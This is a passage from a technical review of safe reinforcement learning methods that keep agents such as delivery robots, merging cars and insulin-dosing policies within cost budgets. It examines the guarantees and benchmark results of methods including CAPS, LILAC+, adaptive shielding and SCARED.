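In theory, every planned episode complies with the cost budget with probability one, but the guarantee for real episodes adds an error that depends on how often the log contains each state-action pair the episode visits. If each pair appears only once, as is typical in continuous tasks, the extra cost in a long episode can be 100 times the error constant for a single visit at a discount factor of 0.99.

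Randomness causes a deeper problem, because the formula selects episodes by their outcomes. Suppose the log has 100 rounds of plan A, which goes through the hall, and 100 of plan B. The hall was empty in ten of the A rounds, so those rounds cost nothing. With a budget of 3 and $\alpha=1$, the formula keeps those ten rounds and gives them a total probability of 98%. The robot would nearly always head for the hall and find it busy nine times in ten. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is exact only when actions have predictable results. Staying close to the log limits the error, and replanning lets the robot react, but only after it has incurred some of the cost.

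TREBI also had a large real-world trial, which is rare in this field. For ten days it placed bids on an advertising platform for advertisers who each set a minimum return on investment that could change daily. It missed the target in 14.7% of cases, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative and 22.9% for a conventional multiplier method, and advertisers' total payments were also the highest. The multiplier method was at an unfair disadvantage because the team had trained it only for the average budget, while actual budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. The best alternative is a fairer comparison because it could also adapt.

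### Switching between policies at every step

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use ordinary offline learning to train at least two policies, one that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. Their method, CAPS, learns one value function for reward, $Q^r$, and one for cost, $Q^c$. Each policy then imitates logged actions, with more weight on those that suit its aim. In one version, policy $k$ maximises

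$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[e^{\beta\left(A^r(s,a)-\lambda_k A^c(s,a)\right)}\log\pi_k(a\mid s)\Big],$$

where $A^r$ and $A^c$ are the advantages of the logged action in reward and cost, and $\beta$ sets how selective the imitation is. The reward policy uses only $A^r$, the cautious policy only $-A^c$, and any others use different fixed weights $\lambda_k$. Another version maximises a similar combination of the value functions, with a bonus for randomness and a penalty for departing from logged actions.

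At each state, every policy proposes an action. CAPS discards any action whose predicted future cost plus the cost so far exceeds the budget, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it takes the proposed action with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the robot has already incurred a cost of 1 when its three policies make these proposals.

| Proposed action | Predicted reward to come | Predicted cost to come | Total cost | Budget of 8 | Budget of 5 |
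|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the hall | 9 | 6 | 7 | Chosen | Blocked |
| Take the side corridor | 6 | 3 | 4 | Allowed | Chosen |
| Go round the back | 3 | 1 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |

If the owner cuts the budget from 8 to 5 at this moment, the robot changes its choice immediately. With a budget of 1, no action would be within budget, so the robot would go round the back.

The predicted reward of 9 for the hall is based on the robot following the reward policy from then on, while the predicted cost of 6 is based on it following the cautious policy. The robot might therefore enter the hall for the reward, find a few steps later that continuing would break the budget, and turn back having earned little. For this reason, Chemingui and colleagues call choosing actions by predicted reward a heuristic.

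Their safety theorem assumes that $Q^c$ is exact and that the cautious policy really does minimise cost. Let $V^c_t(s)$ be the lowest achievable expected cost from state $s$ at step $t$, and $c_{<t}$ the cost so far. The expected cost from then on is at most

$$\max\big\{V^c_t(s),\ d-c_{<t}\big\}+(T-t)\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. If actions have fully predictable results, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent stays within budget whenever that is possible.

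The last term can be large when costs are random. Suppose the budget is 2 and the robot comes to three shortcuts in turn, each of which costs 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. CAPS allows the first because its expected cost of 2 is within the budget. If that shortcut costs nothing, the whole budget remains and CAPS allows the next one for the same reason. The expected total is $2+1+0.5=3.5$, and seven episodes in eight end over budget.

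### What the benchmarks found

The CAPS experiments used 38 tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for offline safe learning that covers robot navigation, locomotion and simulated driving. Each method ran at three budgets, with three training seeds and 20 episodes per seed. The budgets were 20, 40 and 80 on the harder navigation and speed-limit tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 on the rest. A method counted as safe on a task if its cost divided by the budget, averaged over all these runs, was at most 1.

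With the offline learning algorithms IQL and SAC+BC, CAPS was safe on 34 and 30 tasks respectively. CDT was safe on 19 by the paper's count, but on 18 in the paper's table. CDT often earned more reward, partly by exceeding the cost budget. The results for separate budgets are more informative than the average, which can hide failures at tight budgets. For example, relative costs of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5 would average 0.9 and count as safe.

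| Budget (harder tasks in brackets) | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10) | 18 of 38 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 (20) | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 (30) | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 (40) | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 (60) | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 (80) | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CDT needs a target return as well as a budget, and its developers had set the targets by hand for certain budgets. Chemingui and colleagues had to guess the targets for the other budgets, so some of the combinations they requested may have been infeasible. But CDT also trailed at budgets of 10 (20), 20 (40) and 40 (80), where the original targets were available.

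CAPS has trouble meeting small budgets, possibly because its policies share most of one neural network. Sharing improves the overall results but makes the cautious policy less cautious. In one navigation task with SAC+BC, the cautious policy had a cost near 0 when trained separately and about 20 when it shared the network. An agent that falls back on the shared policy cannot meet a budget of 10.

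Later work confirms that tight budgets are hard to meet. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on the same 38 tasks, always with a budget of 10. CAPS was safe on 21 tasks, CDT on 16 and TREBI on 15. CCAC, a 2025 method that gives the budget to both the policy and its value estimates, was safe on 20. FISOR, which ignores the budget and simply tries to avoid cost, was safe on 27, more than any of these four, so caution evidently matters more than knowing the exact budget when the budget is small.

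Their own planner, SDGD, was safe on 36. They found that TREBI's cost predictions for half-finished plans correlate poorly with the true costs, so its nudges away from danger often come at the wrong time. SDGD instead trains the diffusion model with the budget as an input, compares its output with and without the budget, and exaggerates the difference. It uses nudges only to increase reward. To keep these nudges from leading towards danger, SDGD trains its reward predictor to give a very low score to any plan that incurs cost in its first few steps, which the robot will execute before it can replan.

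On the two tasks where SDGD failed, its mean cost was 2.7 and 4.6 times the budget. It makes about two decisions per second on a powerful graphics card, twice as many as TREBI but too few for many robots. Chen and colleagues also changed the budget within an episode, from 1 to 3 to 10, and SDGD kept its cost below the current limit. Both changes raised the budget. Lowering it is harder, because the agent may already have incurred more cost than the new budget allows.

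Some recent methods train for a single budget, which the user has to choose beforehand. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only compliant episodes and shifts their cost values so that each starts exactly at the budget. This gives a sequence model many more training examples for that budget. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate on small budgets. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a multiplier from a short list and briefly runs offline learning with it. Retraining for each new budget may be worthwhile if the budget rarely changes.

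### New constraints from old experience

A change in the rules can alter what counts as cost as well as how much of it is allowed. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) handles this by describing what each old policy does in terms of *features* that a new rule might use, such as parcels delivered, near-collisions and crossings of wet floor. A policy's *successor features* are the expected discounted future totals of each feature. If a new reward or cost is a weighted sum of features, it is easy to predict for an old policy by applying the same weights to that policy's successor features and adding the results.

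| Plan | Parcels | Near-collisions | Wet crossings | Cost under the old rule | Cost under a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The old rule assigns a cost of 1 to each near-collision, and the new rule assigns a cost of 1 to each wet crossing. With a budget of 3, the robot can determine without any trials that plan A now complies and plan B does not.

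SFT-CoP can also combine old policies. It first estimates a multiplier for the new task by repeatedly finding the old policy with the highest penalised value and adjusting the multiplier according to whether that policy meets the limit. At each state, it then takes the action with the highest penalised value under any of the old policies. If only the budget changes, SFT-CoP needs only a new multiplier.

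Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from this transfer. The bound is smaller when the new task resembles an old one and when the multiplier is accurate. But it applies to the penalised value, in which extra reward can offset extra cost, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the budget.

In a gridworld, a simulated two-link arm and a navigation task, SFT-CoP generally had fewer failures than transfer methods without explicit constraints. It also did much better than CPO trained without transfer. Fixing the multiplier at 0 or 1, or updating it less often, caused more failures. The agent still had failures during learning because it had to explore.

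The method needs features that already cover every hazard a later rule could mention. If the owner bans noise near patients and no feature records noise, no choice of weights can express the rule. The environment's dynamics must also stay the same, and the agent must choose from a finite list of actions. The agent must be told the new weights or learn them from experience, which may mean incurring the cost first. Some mixture of the old policies must comply with the new constraint.

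## Adjusting constraints as operating conditions change

A policy that accepts a new cost budget can still fail when the same actions start to have different effects, as they do on a wet floor. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how serious this problem can be in simulated diabetes care. They trained policies on one patient and tested them on others, whereas SPIN's diabetes experiment changed one patient's physiology over time.

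The agent can recommend an insulin dose or carbohydrates every five minutes. It observes the patient's glucose readings, recent insulin and upcoming meals, but not the insulin sensitivity and absorption rates that determine how glucose will respond. The team trained eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and several multiplier methods, for three kinds of treatment and three age groups. Each policy trained on one patient with a cost budget of 100 per simulated day, then managed nine new patients for a week each. A policy counted as safe if it kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and kept a clinical risk index, which penalises low glucose more heavily than high, below 5.

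| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
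| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both criteria on the training patients, but none did on the new patients. On average, those seven kept glucose in the target range for about two and a half fewer hours a day, a drop of about 10 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to control glucose, so its stable results don't indicate robustness.

The criteria are clinical, so these figures don't show how far the policies exceeded their cost budget on new patients. Training on one patient also makes this a severe test, and policies trained on a varied group might degrade less. Still, the physical differences between patients were enough to make the policies unsafe, even though the budget and the cost function stayed the same.

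### Forecasting conditions and tightening the rules

LILAC+, the method that Tomashevskiy proposes for continual learning, adjusts the constraints themselves. The general aim, such as avoiding collisions, stays fixed, while the specific rules that serve it change with the surroundings. At each step, LILAC+ does the following:

1. It detects the current conditions, such as traffic density.
2. It forecasts the conditions over the next few steps by counting how often each has followed each other one in the past, with an added preference for no change.
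3. It tightens the rules to fit. If it expects dense traffic, for example, it may require a longer gap to the car in front, a larger gap for merging and a lower closing speed.
4. It compares how fast the agent would have to adapt with how fast it can, and tightens the rules further if the agent is too slow.
5. It turns the remaining cost budget into a limit for the next step.
6. It checks the policy's proposed action against all these limits and replaces the action if it breaks any of them.

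The same constraints can also add penalties to the reward while the policy is learning.

For the fourth step, let $\Delta$ be a measure of how different two sets of conditions are, and let $\hat\kappa_t$ and $\hat\kappa_{t+H}$ be the current conditions and those forecast for $H$ steps later. The required speed and its ratio to the achievable speed $v^{\text{cap}}$ are

$$v^{\text{req}}_t=\frac{\Delta(\hat\kappa_{t+H},\hat\kappa_t)}{H},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{v^{\text{req}}_t}{v^{\text{cap}}_t}.$$

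A forecast change of 6 units over ten steps requires a speed of 0.6 units per step. If the agent can manage only 0.4, the ratio of required to achievable speed is 1.5. The rules become stricter whenever this ratio exceeds 1.

However, the paper's method for estimating the achievable speed doesn't quite fit this definition. It uses the size of the largest recent change from which the safety layer recovered without using its fallback action, which is a distance rather than a speed. An agent that took ten steps to recover from a change of 4 has a true speed of 0.4, but the method gives 4. The ratio is then 0.15, and the rules don't change.

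The fifth step uses an allocator. With $B_t$ for the remaining budget, $N_t$ for the number of steps left and $R_t$ for the predicted risk, the limit on the cost of the next step is

$$\tau_t=\frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho_t-1)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. (Both this formula and the ratio above also have a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.) With 6 units left and 20 steps to go, an even split allows 0.3 per step. If the risk term $\alpha R_t$ is 0.5 and the speed term is also 0.5, the denominator is 2 and the limit falls to 0.15.

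This caution mostly delays cost rather than preventing it. If both terms keep these values and the agent uses its full limit at every step, the limit rises to 0.21 with ten steps left and 0.75 at the last step. The agent then uses 5.25 of its 6 units in total. Delaying cost makes sense if the danger will soon pass, but less so if it lasts until the end of the episode.

A per-step limit works best for costs that build up gradually. If each near-collision costs 1, splitting the remaining budget of 6 evenly over the remaining steps blocks every near-collision until six steps remain, then allows one at each step.

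### The highway-merging experiment

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a simulator where a car has to merge onto a busy highway. The comparison below averages 30 runs under the strongest changes in conditions. Each time step on which the car broke a safety rule is one violation, so a long near-miss counts as several.

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
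| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of those that remained but lost another 8% of the reward. Fixed constraints lowered the reward by about 0.36 units for each violation they prevented, while LILAC+ lowered it by about 3 units for each further one. That larger loss may be acceptable if a violation can be a crash.

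The experiment doesn't include a stricter set of fixed constraints, which might also have reduced violations to 1.55 for a similar loss of reward. So it can't fully separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of being more careful. LILAC+ had fewer violations than the fixed constraints while keeping less distance overall, which is some evidence that adapting helped. Using only some of the three kinds of constraint (for conditions, adaptation speed and budget) also led to more violations than using all three.

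The result is also limited because the experiment uses one environment and only two main baselines, neither of them an established constrained algorithm such as CPO. The detector reads the conditions from the simulator's own state, so the experiment tests LILAC+ only when detection is almost perfect.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee for LILAC+ depends on five assumptions. The detected and forecast conditions must be accurate enough, and the constraints must correctly represent what is dangerous under those conditions. The limit per step must be a valid share of the remaining budget. Some action must satisfy all the constraints, or a safe fallback must exist. Conditions must also change gradually enough for forecasts to remain useful.

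If all this holds, every action the agent takes satisfies the constraints almost by definition, because the safety layer replaces any action that doesn't. The budget guarantee is more informative. With $N$ steps left, the agent can use at most $1/N$ of the remaining budget on the next step, so it can't exceed the budget by the end of the episode.

A wrong forecast undermines this because the agent checks each action's expected cost before acting. If actual costs are somewhat higher than forecast, the allocator partly compensates by subtracting them from the budget, which lowers later limits. It can't compensate for a single crash that costs more than the remaining budget.

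Abrupt change is a particular problem for a forecaster that counts past transitions and is biased towards predicting no change. It can't predict conditions that haven't occurred before, so the rules will still fit the old conditions when the new ones arrive. Even with a good change detector, the rules may be updated too late.

There may also be no admissible action. A car near the end of its merging lane, with traffic too close ahead and behind, may be unable to satisfy every distance rule. An overspent budget has the same effect, because it gives a negative limit and no action can cost less than zero. Tightening the rules makes this more likely, and LILAC+ tightens them most when driving is already difficult. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the method can't guarantee safety in these cases and that whether the fallback is feasible needs more study.

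### Inferring conditions that the agent cannot observe

Unlike the simulator's traffic conditions, friction, mass and insulin sensitivity cannot be read directly. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) infer such physical parameters from how a robot moves. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction can change between episodes but stay the same within each one.

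The method uses a *function encoder*, a small set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ that learn in advance from 1,000 recorded episodes under varied conditions. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

During an episode, the program finds the weights $b_i$ that best fit the movements it has seen so far. Suppose one network predicts that the robot will slide 1 metre after braking, as on a dry floor, and another predicts 3 metres, as on ice. If the robot actually slides 1.6 metres, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fit. (Real networks don't usually correspond to such recognisable conditions.) The weights also summarise the current conditions, so the policy receives them as an extra input. Calculating them is fast, and the networks don't change.

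A shield then uses these predictions whenever the robot is close to a hazard:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The function encoder predicts where each would lead.
3. The shield calculates how much room each action would leave beyond the minimum safe distance, and subtracts $2\Gamma_t$ as a margin for error.
4. It picks at random among the best actions with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

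The error allowance $\Gamma_t$ comes from *conformal prediction*, which sets a margin from the sizes of past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the basic version sets the margin to the 98th smallest error. The shield uses an adaptive version, which keeps adjusting the margin to recent errors. It subtracts $\Gamma_t$ twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazard may be wrong. If an action would leave 10 cm to spare and $\Gamma_t$ is 3 cm, the action scores 4 cm and passes. If predictions get worse and $\Gamma_t$ rises to 6 cm, the same action scores −2 cm and fails.

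Kwon and colleagues also add a penalty during training for choosing actions close to ones with a high expected cost. The penalty always lies between −1 and 0, so its weight is easier to set than a Lagrange multiplier. It is zero for any policy that never incurs cost, so it doesn't affect the choice among such policies.

### What adaptive shielding proves

The theorem bounds the long-run share of steps that incur a cost. If the prediction error stays within $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, this share is at most

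$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the shield's check. The result also assumes that the policy proposes enough actions to find a safe one if there is one. Unlike the guarantee for LILAC+, this bound includes the case where no action is admissible, but nobody knows $\bar\epsilon$ in advance.

The experiments used $\delta=0.02$. If no action passes the safety check in 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%. Even if a safe action always exists, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000, although the agents trained with a cost budget of zero. An earlier version of the work, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, stated that the mechanism satisfies probabilistic safety guarantees. The later paper describes only a connection between prediction errors and the average cost rate.

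The bound also doesn't cover the start of an episode. For the first 100 steps the shield has no error margin, because it is still collecting the errors it needs to set one. These steps don't affect a long-run average, but they come just after the hidden conditions have changed, when the agent has the least information about them.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes a more formal approach. The user writes a logical model of the system with bounds on the unknown quantities, and the method uses it to derive a monitor for the controller and a fallback policy. Observations improve the bounds while the system runs. The safety condition can't refer to these bounds, so new knowledge may change which actions the shield permits but not what counts as safe. The user has to supply a good enough model, whereas the function encoder learns one from data.

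### What adaptive shielding measured

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each. They trained the agents with the hidden quantities at 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. Most tests used values outside that range, at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and three of the four tasks had extra hazards. The competing algorithms received the true values as input, while the new method had to infer its own description of the conditions. The full method was consistently close to the best combination of high return and low cost. CPO also kept costs low but earned lower returns.

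The figures from the end of training are less impressive. The full method adds the shield and the training penalty to RCPO, a multiplier method whose policies incurred a cost on 0.6% to 2.5% of steps. With 50 proposed actions per decision, the full method had a lower cost rate than RCPO in seven of the eight tasks. It did so in only two tasks with 20 actions and in four with 10. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs. The benefit was clearer for PPO-Lag in one circling task, where the cost rate fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. The shield made episodes 5% to 45% slower to run, which was not a serious obstacle.

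Another experiment suggests that detecting the conditions, such as how slippery the floor is, isn't enough for an agent to learn to act well in them. Kwon and colleagues gave six existing algorithms the true hidden values and compared training under fixed and varying conditions. For the simpler robot, varying the conditions cut the combined return from 25.9 to 16.5 and more than doubled the cost, from 18.0 to 38.4.

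### Shielding the diabetes policies

Kwon, Lamp and Feng applied the same idea to the policies that had failed on new patients. Their model combines several glucose forecasts for the next two hours, weighting them to fit each patient's data. The shield forecasts the effects of the doses the policy is most likely to choose, each combined with every possible meal size. If glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL or rise too high, the shield cuts the odds of choosing that action by a factor of about 150 or more, but doesn't forbid it. Because this kind of shield doesn't change the policy's weights, it could also correct an in-context policy.

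The shield raised the number of combinations of algorithm and treatment that met both clinical criteria on new patients from two to 14, out of 24. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, CPO's time in range rose from 81.5% to 95.1%. The shield barely helped PCPO, because it can only select from the actions a policy already considers and so can't turn a bad policy into a good one.

Fixed rules did much worse here than on the highway. The team also tried a simple shield, like those in commercial pumps, that stops insulin at set glucose levels. For type 1 patients under PPO-Lag, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell. Insulin acts slowly, so a rule that responds only to the current reading often corrects too late and too much.

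The theorem for the predictive shield assumes that, with some stated probability, the model overestimates glucose by at most 10 mg/dL over the next two hours. Any action that passes the 80 mg/dL check then keeps glucose above the clinical limit of 70 with at least that probability. The theorem doesn't cover actions that fail the check but that the policy chooses anyway. It also doesn't apply when glucose is already between 60 and 80, where the shield makes no forecasts because small errors had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

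The 10-point margin also looks too small for some patients. The model's average error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main forecasting test, but in a separate test on new patients it ranged from 8 to 30 across groups and was highest for children with type 1 diabetes. The shield may still help these children on average, but the theorem offers them little assurance. Kwon, Lamp and Feng add that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts for any patient.

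## Pretraining a policy to adapt within a budget without weight updates

Shields like those for the diabetes policies infer hidden conditions with one model and correct the actions of a separate policy. Another option is to train a single network that learns about a new task from experience and changes its own behaviour accordingly. This is in-context reinforcement learning. At step $t$ of episode $k$, the policy has the form

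$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t^k,\,H_t^k),$$

where the history $H_t^k$ contains the states, actions, rewards and costs so far, including those of earlier episodes. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed after pretraining, so only the growing history can change the agent's behaviour in a given state. If the delivery robot hits a trolley by the lifts on its first morning in a new hospital, that collision is part of its input on the second.

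Moeini and colleagues give practical reasons for not updating the weights. A deployed robot may be unable to compute weight updates, and the updates need careful tuning and can erase skills the robot already had. An in-context agent only needs enough computing power to run its network.

### Two ways to train an in-context learner

The first way is to imitate another learning algorithm. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved the complete record of each run, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. With $N$ of these learning histories, the training loss is

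$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid s_t^{(n)},H_t^{(n)}\big).$$

The network can predict the next action well only if it models how the source algorithm improves. The history must therefore span several episodes, since a short extract shows what the policy does but not how it improves. Training only on an expert's episodes doesn't work either, because an expert that goes straight to a known goal never demonstrates how to search for one.

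One test of algorithm distillation gave the agent ten options and 100 tries. The reward was behind an odd-numbered option 95% of the time during training, and behind an even-numbered option 95% of the time in the test. Algorithm distillation handled this reversal better than RL², a 2016 method, and much better than imitation of experts. Across the tasks tested, it also needed less experience to learn a new task than the algorithm it had imitated.

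RL² takes the second way, direct reinforcement learning over many tasks. The network receives its history as input and learns to maximise its total return over several episodes of each task. Training rewards exploration in the first episode if it raises the return in later ones, so the network can discover its own way to explore. This method requires live access to many tasks, usually in a simulator, while distillation can work from stored records.

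### Safety while the agent is still learning

A conventional constrained agent makes most of its mistakes in training, before anyone deploys it. An in-context agent explores each new task during deployment, so its mistakes there are real. Moeini and colleagues therefore apply the cost budget $d$ to each of the $K$ episodes in a deployment:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau_k)\big]\le d\ \ \text{for every } k,$$

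where $R(\tau_k)$ and $C(\tau_k)$ are the return and cost of episode $k$.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses a weaker constraint that limits the average cost over the $K$ episodes, so low-cost later episodes can offset high-cost early ones.

Moeini and colleagues built a safe version of algorithm distillation, safe AD, as a baseline for their method. It imitates the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a multiplier on cost. Like CDT, it takes a target return and a budget as inputs. It also has the same mismatch as CDT, because the budget input is the future cost in training but the remaining budget in deployment.

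The histories also contain few examples of an agent deliberately using a generous budget to earn more reward. The team ran PPO-Lagrangian with three cost limits for the grid world, but only with a limit of zero for the four robot tasks. The histories still included high costs, but mostly from the early stages of learning, when the agent was incompetent.

### SCARED and its single multiplier

Their main method, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), uses direct reinforcement learning. Each training history has a newly sampled task and budget. As in CDT, the policy receives the remaining budget as an input, which resets to the full budget each episode. The paper calls this input the cost-to-go, although it defines that term as future cost.

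With $K$ constraints, the textbook approach is to have $K$ Lagrange multipliers. This requires fixing the number of episodes in advance, and if some training histories are shorter than others, the multipliers for late episodes get fewer updates. Moeini and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They use one multiplier for all episodes, since the cost function and budget are the same in each. A single ordinary multiplier would also penalise cost in episodes that already comply, so theirs applies only to the overshoot. If $g_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau_k)]-d$ is the amount by which episode $k$ is over budget, the policy maximises

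$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,g_k(\pi)\big),$$

and the multiplier then changes according to the worst episode, with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\max_k g_k(\pi)\Big).$$

In the delivery robot's original problem, with a budget of 3, an ordinary multiplier cycled forever. With the same learning rate of 0.1, SCARED's update raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, where it stays. The multiplier settles because SCARED, like FCPO, only needs the penalty weight to be large enough.

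Unlike these equations, the practical algorithm decides whether to penalise an episode from its realised cost rather than its expected cost. In the 2/7 mixture, every episode that uses plan A therefore incurs a penalty, even though the average cost is within budget. The multiplier rises by 5 times the learning rate if any of the $K$ episodes used plan A, and falls by 2 times the learning rate if none did. With 50 episodes, these changes balance when the robot uses A in about 0.7% of episodes, which gives an expected return of 4.04 instead of 5.71. For this robot, the practical version is much closer to a hard limit on each episode's cost.

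(This assumes that the multiplier responds to the costliest episode, as in the equation. The printed pseudocode resets the running maximum at every episode, so it would use only the last episode's cost. That is probably a misprint.)

The penalty in an over-budget episode applies to all predicted future cost, not only the overshoot. A large multiplier may therefore push costs further below the budget than necessary.

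Training also carries a risk in the other direction, because it uses one multiplier for many budgets. The penalty doesn't let low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, but the update to the multiplier that weights the penalty does. In the pseudocode, this update adds up the worst episode's cost minus the budget across all the histories in a batch. Suppose one history has a budget of 1 and a worst cost of 4, and another has a budget of 15 and a worst cost of 10. They contribute +3 and −5, so the multiplier falls even though the first history was far over budget.

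### Testing the fixed-point theorem

A fixed point is a policy and a multiplier that the exact update leaves unchanged. According to the theorem, the policy in every fixed point is optimal and keeps every episode within budget. Conversely, every optimal policy forms a fixed point with any multiplier of at least $\lambda^*$, the largest of the $K$ optimal multipliers in the textbook version.

The first half has a short proof. If the update leaves the multiplier unchanged, the worst overshoot cannot be positive, so every episode stays within budget. Policies that stay within budget incur no penalty, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective must have the highest return of all policies that stay within budget.

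The second half of the theorem is wrong as stated, because "any multiplier" is too strong. In the appendix, the proof that the multiplier stays unchanged covers only the case where it equals $\lambda^*$. Suppose the robot's budget is 10 and its optimal policy is always to use plan A, which costs 8, so $\lambda^*=0$. According to the theorem, plan A and a multiplier of 1 form a fixed point. But the overshoot is −2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the multiplier falls to 0.8, then 0.6, and eventually to zero. Zero is the only multiplier that stays fixed when every episode is strictly under budget, though larger ones also stay fixed if at least one episode uses its budget exactly.

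This error doesn't affect the main result, since every optimal policy still has at least one fixed point. The theorem's assumptions are a more serious limitation. It requires a zero duality gap, meaning that the right multipliers give the highest return the constraints allow. It also requires the policy to maximise the penalised objective exactly at every update, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. Moeini and colleagues leave a full proof of convergence to future work.

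The theorem also doesn't bound the cost on a task the agent hasn't trained on. The agent can only optimise over its training tasks, and the proof doesn't connect their hazards to those of a new building. All the evidence that SCARED stays within budget on new tasks is therefore experimental.

### Safe meta-learning and its guarantees

Meta-reinforcement learning also trains on many tasks to make adaptation fast, but many of its methods adapt by updating the weights. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), from 2017, learns starting weights that need only a few updates for a new task. A penalised version subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) uses CPO for the updates instead. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and Sel, 2024)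 gives the first proven bounds on lost reward and constraint violation in this setting. The bounds improve when the tasks are similar, but they are averages over tasks, so good results on some tasks can hide a large violation on another.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stronger guarantee for their method, SafeMeta. It trains a starting policy $\pi_0$ that satisfies the constraint on every task in the distribution. On a new task, each adaptation step then has an explicit solution, which for one constraint is

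$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)-u\,A_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

$A$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages of each action on the new task, $u$ is a Lagrange multiplier and $\eta$ limits the step size. If the starting policy is within the cost budget and the settings are chosen properly, the new policy also stays within the budget and gets at least as much reward. The same holds for each later step, so every policy along the way is safe, which Xu and Zhu call *anytime safety*. The explicit solution also reduces computation, and the abstract of *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing than existing methods.

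The theorem lets the user choose between strict safety and a better reward guarantee. With strict safety, it compares the adapted policy's return with the best possible under a budget reduced by $\epsilon$. Otherwise, it compares the return with the true optimum, but the cost may be up to $\epsilon$ over budget. Here

$$\epsilon=\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha\,A_C^{\max}\,R,$$

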